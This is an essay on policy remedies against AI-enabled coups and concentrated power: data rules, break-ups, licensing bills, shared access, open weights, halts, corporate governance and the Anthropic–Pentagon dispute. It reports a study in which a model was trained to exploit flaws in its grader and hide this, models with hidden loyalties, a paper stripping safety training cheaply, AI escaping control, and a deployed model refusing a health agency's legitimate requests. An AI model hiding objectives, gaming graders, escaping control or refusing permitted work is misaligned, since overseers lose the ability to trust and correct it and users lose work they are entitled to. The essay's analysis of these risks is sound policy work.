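The AI developer would have to remove personal details from its training data and stop training on its users' conversations. If this cost $300 million a year and the slightly weaker model reduced sales by another $200 million, the total would be 5% of the developer's revenue, compared with 40% for the platform. These figures are invented, but the developer's loss could still be small because business customers' data is usually exempt from training already, and a model needs few facts about private individuals to write software. The developer would keep its model, chips and researchers, and the rule would not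 prevent its AI systems from replacing soldiers and officials if they one day became capable of it.

The other remedies would affect the same two companies in different ways.

| Remedy | What the advertising platform loses | What the AI developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Consent rules | Data about people who refuse | Very little |
| Ban on behavioural advertising | Income from targeting, but not necessarily the data | Nothing, unless it starts selling ads |
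| Ban on secret collection | Much of its archive | Some training data |
| Model deletion | The software that predicts clicks | Possibly its main product |
| Compulsory data sharing | Its exclusive hold on the data | Little, unless the rule covers its models or users' chats |
| Collective bargaining | Some income and control, if enough users join | Some income, and freedom to use its models for purposes the contract forbids |

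Limits on data would also have an indirect effect, because advertising helped Google and Meta buy their AI chips. If strict minimisation cut their income by anything like 40%, they would have less to spend on chips. That could slow two of the largest buyers and leave developers without an advertising business facing weaker competition. A privacy law might therefore help Anthropic against Google, much as the GDPR helped Google against small advertising firms.

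### Stopping what AI is used for

People in the ethics camp can object that this comparison concentrates on how companies build models. Data rules also affect what anyone can do with a model afterwards. An AI system that decides who receives a pension needs people's records, and one that looks for dissidents needs their messages and locations. The GDPR generally forbids companies and public bodies to reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. It also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. The contracts Vincent and colleagues propose could go further and forbid particular uses, such as weapons or mass surveillance.

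Data rules matter to political control because a ruler with a large AI workforce can put people under surveillance much more quickly if companies have already recorded their lives. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, detailed population registers that listed people's religion helped the Nazis find Jews. Members of the Dutch resistance attacked the Amsterdam registry in 1943 and burned some of its records, but most survived. Never collecting the information would have been far safer.

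Data rules do less to stop someone who can take power without personal records. Plotters who control the army's AI systems do not need to know how each citizen voted, and once in power they can repeal the rules and collect new data. The GDPR also does not cover national security, and the EU has separate, more permissive rules for the police. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters. Strict data minimisation would leave these officials fewer private records to seize, but the GDPR would not prevent an army from training AI soldiers to obey them.

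## What limits on compute, company size and exclusive access would do

Limits on data don't take away a developer's models or chips, so a government that fears an AI-enabled coup would have to regulate the AI itself. It could separate or break up companies, require licences, make developers share their best models with independent institutions, encourage open weights, or stop anyone from building more capable systems.

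Suppose a developer has just trained a model six months ahead of every rival's and has not released it. Three hundred of its 4,000 employees use the model for research, and the chief executive could cut that number to ten tomorrow. The developer rents its chips from a cloud company that owns a fifth of its shares.

| Remedy | Who could use the model afterwards | Danger it reduces | Danger it may increase |
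|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the cloud company from the developer | The same 300 people | Market lock-in | One less company knows what the developer is doing |
| Split the developer in two | About 150 people in each half | One chief executive's exclusive access | A race between the halves |
| Require a licence for release | The 300 and official testers, then customers if officials approve | Public misuse of a dangerous model | Longer exclusive access if officials refuse |
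| Share the model with independent institutions | The 300 and staff at each institution | A secret plot inside the company | Theft |
| Publish the weights | Anyone with enough chips | Exclusive access and market lock-in | Hacking and other misuse |
| Halt development and use | Nobody | An AI-enabled coup by the developer | Abuse of power by whoever enforces the halt |

### Separating or breaking up companies

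In 1906 the US Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could deny wagons to competing mines. Structural separation applies the same idea to other linked businesses. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose it for AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications.

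In the example, the cloud company would have to sell its shares in the developer and give up any models of its own. It would then have no reason to keep scarce chips from developers that compete with it. But the same 300 people would still be the only ones with access to the model. Separation could also remove a check on the chief executive if the cloud company had to give up its rights to the developer's technology. The rule would change more at Google, whose AI laboratory would have to rent machines from another company.

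Breaking up the developer itself would do more to limit exclusive access. Each half could take a copy of the model, half the chips and half the researchers. Two chief executives would then be six months ahead of everyone else, but neither would be ahead of the other. Each could use the model to look for signs that the other was planning something, and could run only half as many AI workers as the original company.

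Courts work far too slowly to break up a company while it has a six-month lead. The search case against Google took years and has not led to a break-up. Congress would have to pass a rule in advance, such as a limit on how much compute one developer may control.

Break-ups may also make companies race harder. A developer six months ahead can spend three months testing a model and still release it first. If a break-up splits that developer into two equal competitors, either one could fall behind by testing for three months, so both have a reason to test less.

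However, the leading companies already feel this pressure. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the heads of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation in September 2026. They would have little need for a law if each felt free to slow down alone. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a New York Times article about Anthropic, where some employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even if OpenAI carried on, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the suggestion. Splitting a leading developer would add to the existing race unless the government also limited the pace of both halves. Separating cloud companies from developers would not add a leading competitor, and might slow the race by cutting off some of its funding.

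### Thresholds and licences

A reporting rule makes a developer tell the government about a model, while a licensing rule makes it wait for permission. Both need a test for which models they cover. Lawmakers often choose the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

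An H100 chip performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one chip would take about 35 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $3 an hour, that would cost roughly $100 million. A developer with a million H100s could finish in a day and a half.

A threshold this high exempts universities and most start-ups. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. If it keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years, and its developer will not have to report it. The July bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

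The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models above the threshold must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. If the developer in the example planned to sell its model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission. But the act exempts research and testing before release and does not cover military uses, so the 300 employees could probably keep using the model.

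The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Two House Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, tests before internal use, and limits on how fast abilities may grow |
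| MONITOR Act | Democratic senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Democratic representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors want it to set a minimum that states can exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but none of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws.

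A licence that covers only release could make exclusive access last longer. Suppose officials test the model in the example and refuse to approve its release because it is too good at hacking. The public is safer from hackers, but the 300 employees still have access to the model and the chief executive keeps the lead. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test the model before even the employees could use it.

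The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing and in court. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, or about $1.8 billion over six months. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November, and a company of that size might think a decisive lead was worth paying the fine. The bill also threatens criminal prosecution, which would probably be a stronger deterrent.

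The emergency would also have to involve a catastrophic risk, which the July bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone with a weapon or cyberattack, committed an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An executive who used an obedient model to win over generals and officials might cause no such harm until the coup had begun. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and a head of state could build up a loyal AI workforce lawfully. The November revision adds a category for AI that improves itself, but still leaves out what people might do with a model that obeys them.

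Regulators also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a release rule binds developers only as far as the testing agency can keep up with them. It suggests that with about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. A forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes the July bill for creating the official responsible for most of this work in a single line of its definitions.

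### When the White House chooses the users

The United States already has something close to a licensing system, without a law establishing one. Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide which companies could try their most powerful models first. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the administration had begun to make that decision, based on what two people told CNBC in July 2026. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government.

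The administration calls its testing framework voluntary, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported doubts about whether it is. Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

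In the example, the White House might let 20 companies use the model while their competitors waited. The 300 employees would no longer be the only users, but the developer and the 20 companies would now need to stay on good terms with the president. That would make it easy for the president to ask them for favours.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader version of this objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that policies meant to keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it also concentrate control of it. This weakens competition and makes more people depend on the same few models, so one flaw or bad decision can hurt everybody. They prefer making society more resilient, for example by improving software security and letting many people use AI for defence.

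Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest if AI spreads slowly enough for defences to keep up. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic makes that pace less certain, though armies and offices may not adopt AI as quickly as laboratories improve it. The White House's control over access is a problem even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the pace, because who chooses a model's users matters more if the model can topple governments.

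### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls a period when OpenAI openly called for licences for powerful models, which gave critics reason to suspect regulatory capture. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute has repeatedly warned that the largest companies could shape federal AI policy to suit themselves.

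A licence that costs $20 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The smaller company may give up. The same effect helped Google after the GDPR, and it could leave fewer developers able to challenge the leader.

A law can avoid much of this by requiring less of small companies. Policy Gradients explains that the July version of the FRONTIER Act has several levels of duties. Every developer that trains a model above the threshold would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Only companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would need an annual outside audit. Only the largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, would need continuous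 assessment by a licensed organisation. A start-up could therefore build a strong model before facing the most expensive duties.

Large companies can also use their influence to get weaker rules. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could have paid their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

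In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after other safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The draft would have done more to limit government intervention than to impose the expensive rules a company would seek if it wanted to keep competitors out.

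Developers may also influence the people whom regulators ask for advice. In November a group ranging from critics of the safety camp to some of its most worried members signed a statement accusing Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that one signatory, Dan Hendrycks, said several AI safety groups agreed in private but feared losing funding or relationships if they signed. Outsiders cannot check what those groups said, but if Hendrycks is right, some of the experts best able to judge a licence application have a reason to be lenient.

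This objection is a good reason to have government employees do the testing, or at least to stop developers from choosing and paying their own testers. It is a weaker argument against requiring a licence at all, because without one the developer decides alone.

### Sharing the model with independent institutions

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their best AI with several independent institutions before anyone can use it to seize power. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. For example, a developer might have to give its model to a parliamentary audit office, a foreign testing institute and a competitor. These institutions could use it to defend computer networks, or to search the developer's next model for hidden loyalties.

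The institutions would need chips as well as permission to use the model. An audit office that can run only ten copies has little chance of checking everything a developer does with a million. The developer would also have to provide the version its own executives use, and the chief executive must not be able to cut off access when the auditors find something embarrassing.

Every additional institution is another place from which someone could steal the model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each has a 50% chance of noticing a plot and a 2% chance each year of leaking the weights. With one institution, a plot goes unnoticed half the time. With five, it goes unnoticed 3% of the time, and the chance of a leak is about 10% a year. Going from five to ten would reduce the chance of missing a plot to 0.1% but raise the yearly chance of a leak to 18%. In this example, a few institutions provide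 most of the protection.

The calculation assumes that the institutions are independent. If the president can dismiss the heads of all five, they may all overlook the same plot. Five institutions would then protect the public little better than one, but would still be five times as easy to steal from. Keeping the model inside the company is not perfectly secure either. According to Hashim and colleagues, security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI in September and reached many of its secrets about how to build models.

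Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might abolish such arrangements on the way to seizing power. They still think the arrangements could help, because some would be hard for one person to remove and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity for a coup may never decide to attempt one.

### Open weights

Publishing the weights would share the model with everyone with the chips to run it. The developer in the example would immediately lose the lead that model gave it. But it would keep its researchers, training methods and chips, and it could already be using the model to help build the next one.

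Some very large companies support open weights. Scott (2026) reports in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations signed a letter in July 2026 supporting wider use of models that people can download and modify, and that more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Nvidia sells and Microsoft rents out the chips that run these models, so both would profit if many more organisations ran their own. The letter encouraged the use of open models, which is a much weaker measure than a law forcing the leading developer to publish its best one.

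Open weights help with some of the ethics camp's concerns. A firm that builds its software around an open model can switch cloud companies and keep the same model. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so no AI company sees what patients write. But someone who wants to spy on people can also run one without anyone else watching.

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back if it later discovers that the model is dangerous. Other people may also remove the model's safeguards. *BadLlama*, a 2023 paper by Pranav Gade and colleagues, described removing most of the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200. A developer that sells access through its own servers can at least block a customer who tries to use the model to hack a bank.

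The case for keeping weights secret depends partly on how quickly defenders can respond. If a model can find a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can use the same model to find it and send a fix to millions of computers within days. Developing a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is therefore stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, though many hospitals and small firms are slow to install fixes. A delay before general release, like the one for Claude Mythos Preview, gives them more time.

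If model weights were open, the company with the most chips would still command the largest AI workforce. Wider access to the model would help critics understand what those AI workers can do, and might help them defend their own networks. Limiting the number of AI workers would require limiting compute.

### Stopping before anyone has the model

Some people in the safety camp think the surest protection is not to build such systems yet. If no model can replace soldiers and officials, nobody can use one for a coup, and none can escape control. People could spend the time learning how to make AI safe and deciding who should control it. Hashim and colleagues report that in November the researcher Paul Christiano saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year, and thought the process would likely have to slow down.

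In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Congress had not scheduled a vote on it, or on two other AI bills described in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The House also has a kill-switch bill, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). Such a switch helps if an AI system escapes control, but it helps less against a chief executive who controls both the system and the switch.

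California may move faster than Congress. In November a report for the state's governor recommended giving California the power to "cap" self-improving AI and order emergency shutdowns. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December state senators introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The SAFE AI Act would let federal officials limit how fast models' abilities grow, or how much developers put into building them, and require human oversight of AI research. Most of that act would take effect only after 18 months, three times as long as the lead in the example, but its emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

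A cap on training could make the developer's lead permanent if it is set below the capability of the developer's model but exempts existing models. The developer would keep its model, and nobody else could build one as capable. To prevent that, the law would also have to cover use of the existing model. If the law instead bans only the training of models more capable than the developer's, rivals can catch up within six months, and then everyone has to stop at the same point.

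Another proposal would limit the share of compute that companies use for research. Suppose the developer has a million H100s, its nearest rival has 400,000, and both use 70% of them for research. A limit of 30% would cut the developer's research chips from 700,000 to 300,000, and the rival's from 280,000 to 120,000. Both would slow down, but the developer would still have two and a half times as many research chips as its rival. The developer would also have 400,000 chips free for other uses, which would give it a reason to sell access to the model instead of keeping it secret.

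Whoever enforces a halt would have to find large groups of chips, inspect data centres and stop work inside private companies. Finding the chips is easier because a few companies own most of them. But a halt in one country could let another take the lead, so in July employees of frontier AI companies organised an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, asking the US government to support an international slowdown. Scott worries that under such a plan the same few companies would become essential to writing the rules, while the companies behind the open-weights letter spread weaker models everywhere else.

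In September President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A later president might accept a halt for companies but exempt the government's own systems. That would be especially dangerous if the military kept building AI, because the head of state could get the exclusive access that the halt was supposed to prevent.

Supporters of a halt can reply that the power to stop AI is much narrower than the power to use it, because an inspector who closes a data centre does not gain an AI workforce. Orders can also expire after 90 days and go before a judge, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. These limits make abuse less likely as long as officials obey the courts and the government's own data centres have to close too.

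A long halt would require more intrusive enforcement each year. If the compute needed for training kept falling by two-thirds each year, a run that now takes a million H100s a day and a half would take a single H100 about 25 days in ten years. Inspectors would then have to monitor how every owner of such a chip used it, which would require a surveillance system of its own. The trend might slow, particularly if a halt reduced research on training efficiency. After a three-year halt, the same run would still take a thousand H100s nearly two months, so inspectors could ignore personal computers and concentrate on data centres.

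## Which institutions each camp trusts with the power

Any power to close data centres, license models or decide what data companies may keep has to belong to some institution. Many in the safety camp hope AI companies will follow well-designed internal rules, while the ethics camp mostly expects companies to abandon such rules once they become expensive. Members of both camps also disagree about whether governments deserve more trust than companies.

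### Rules inside the model

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Davidson and colleagues want developers to include rules against helping with coups. For instance, a model should obey the law, and a model that does AI research should refuse to help anyone bypass security or build a hidden loyalty into an AI system. Several independent groups would then try to get the model to break these rules.

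The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 instructs the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out the use of OpenAI's models for mass surveillance.

Suppose the chief executive of a developer with a six-month lead asks its unreleased model how to win over a country's generals. A model with Anthropic's rule ought to refuse. But the developer trains the model, so the chief executive could order a version without the rule. Anthropic's constitution covers only its main general-use models, and Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that even senior executives cannot get around. Without it, the rule restrains customers and junior employees much more than the chief executive.

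Safeguards can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. After such refusals, a government may worry that a model would also refuse requests from its military.

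Rules do not help if a model only pretends to follow them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that graded its answers and to conceal that it was doing so, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Auditors therefore seem to need access that developers can refuse unless a law requires it. Someone plotting to seize power might also train a much more capable model than this one to hide its loyalty to them.

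### Who can overrule the founders

Anthropic has tried to limit its own leaders and investors through its ownership structure. It filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and they were trading by 20 November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The company has five classes of shares and offered only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Its trustees are not allowed to own shares directly, so they have less reason to put profit first.

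The seven co-founders control almost everything else. Their holding company owns a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes, as Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live*, so they could approve a merger even if every other shareholder opposed it. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

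The directors the trust elects could in principle dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But shareholders can change the trust's powers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together have enough votes to overrule the trust. If a change needed two-thirds of the votes, for example, the founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or a third of everyone else's votes, and employees who admire the founders might well supply them.

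The founders lose their controlling vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns. This is a real benefit, but the structure does not limit the founders' own power while they hold the controlling vote.

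Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, although it then owned only about 26% of the shares. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. However, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the charity and can go to court if it neglects its purpose. Anthropic has no charity above it, so these officials have no similar role there.

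OpenAI's history shows that such powers can be weak in practice. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the employees' threat gave them more power than the board. If AI could do their work, threatening to leave would give employees little power, whether they wanted to support a chief executive or stop one.

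| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in a model specification | A model that helps with a power grab | The developer, by retraining the model |
| Audit for hidden loyalties | A model that secretly serves one person | The developer, by limiting what auditors can examine |
| Anthropic's trust | A board that serves only investors | The founders and employees together |
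| Anthropic founders' special share | Control by outside shareholders | No outside shareholder, while at least three founders stay |
| OpenAI's foundation | Profit coming before the company's mission | Its own directors, or employees who threaten to leave |

### "Zero trust"

The AI Now Institute opposes relying on company promises and lists a "zero-trust" agenda among its five strategies for AI policy. The term comes from computer security, where a zero-trust network checks every user, including those already inside. AI Now and two other campaign groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, set out the idea in *Zero Trust AI Governance* in August 2023. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws immediately, adopt simple prohibitions that companies cannot easily evade, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful.

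Google's record supports this distrust. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested its work on military drones, the company promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. A zero-trust advocate would care little whether the people who made the promise were sincere, since their successors could withdraw it.

The two camps agree more than their reputations suggest. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to require audits, security and shared access instead of relying on goodwill. The camps differ more over the burden of proof. An audit may find no hidden loyalty in a very capable model, but nobody knows how to prove that it has none. Requiring that proof might therefore amount to banning the most capable models. Some members of both camps would welcome a ban, while others would lose tools they hope to use for defence. Zero trust in companies also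 requires considerable trust in whoever enforces the rules, usually the state.

### Two fears about the state

In 2021 Shoshana Zuboff mainly described how companies and intelligence agencies came to share an interest in surveillance after 2001. Her *Notes from the New Frontier of Power* argues that the 2024 US election turned this shared interest into an open bargain, and calls the result the fusion scenario. In this scenario, company leaders offer the president their wealth and their power over information. In return, they want protection from laws anywhere in the world that would limit their business. The state lets them keep taking people's data, and they help the state use it.

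In the same series, Sebastian Smart cites Mark Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta would work with President Trump to resist foreign governments that regulate American platforms. Nai Lee Kalema, another contributor, warns that a government that relies on technology companies for its daily work loses the skills to manage without them.

Davidson and colleagues fear a head of state whose AI systems obey nobody else. Such a leader could start without robot soldiers, using loyal AI in government offices to monitor opponents, censor critics and produce propaganda until elections were no longer a threat. Zuboff would recognise most of this. But in the fusion scenario the state and the company need each other, and either can end the bargain. A head of state who has a copy of a very capable model and the chips to run it may no longer need the company. Davidson and colleagues add that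 a successful plotter could later replace even close allies with AI.

The remedies differ accordingly. Zuboff would end the bargain by outlawing data extraction. Davidson and colleagues would limit how officials use AI, for instance by forbidding government systems to serve one party's interests, and would give legislatures the expertise to oversee that use. Zuboff's remedy also depends on public law, which is a problem if the government has already allied with the companies. She and her colleagues look partly to other countries for an answer. Smart points to Brazil, whose Supreme Court banned the social network X for 40 days because it had not met legal requirements.

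### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought openly over who should decide how the company's model, Claude, is used. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the use of Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can choose and kill targets without a human decision.

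In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, though a better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables kinds that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would offer little protection. For example, US agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine millions of them into profiles of individual people. Such profiling would apply the AI that worries the safety camp to the data that worries Zuboff.

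On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions or label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military. The first threat treated Claude as too important to give up, although the second treated it as too dangerous to use. Hegseth also told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised concerns like its own.

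Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and formally designated it a risk in early March. He used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
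|---|---|---|
| Who decided | District judge Rita Lin | Three appeals judges, by two to one |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Ruling | The designation was unlawful | The designation was lawful |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | Hegseth could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude |
| Effect | Blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Let the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

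Lin found the government's evidence thin. The government's whole case was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the designation became final, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic and said it was free to choose another supplier.

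The majority in Washington gave Hegseth far more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also worried that restricted models might shut down during an operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called AI "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), an argument that would apply to every other supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by hostile states and that it does not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

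On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

A court victory might come too late to restore Anthropic's position. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). In June, Trump had also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or changing a model that troops depend on.

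### Opposite lessons

Critics of state power saw a government punishing a company for refusing to help it spy on citizens. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google all supported Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several of these groups are natural allies of the ethics camp. Anthropic argues that the ruling would expose any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

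People who worry more about companies objected that nobody had elected Amodei. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer thought that a supplier on which military missions depend should not keep control over lawful uses of its technology. This objection has force even for someone who shares Anthropic's two concerns, because seven founders whom no shareholder can outvote might one day refuse something that voters badly need.

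AI Now's zero-trust principle instead suggests that Congress should set the limits. Americans had these two protections only because one company insisted on them, and that company had just agreed to give up most of its other restrictions. It also had no technical means of enforcing the protections and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A congressional ban on AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans would apply to every supplier and to the government itself. Amodei's point that existing law had not anticipated such surveillance also supports legislation.

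The case poses a harder problem for the safety camp. Davidson and colleagues recommend writing rules against coups into government contracts, and prefer rules that the technology enforces, because one leader cannot simply set them aside. But Katsas upheld the designation because the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would alter Claude. If Anthropic had built its limits into the model, the Pentagon would have had a stronger argument. So a legitimate government has good reason to reject the safeguard that would work best against a would-be dictator. A legislature might resolve this by requiring the same limits from every supplier, so that no company appears to be imposing its own.

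The dispute also complicates the fusion scenario, because Anthropic refused the bargain that Zuboff describes. Anthropic had less to gain from it than Meta, since its business does not depend on advertising data. But it estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that estimate, which went unchallenged in Lin's court, gives other companies a clear idea of what refusal might cost them.

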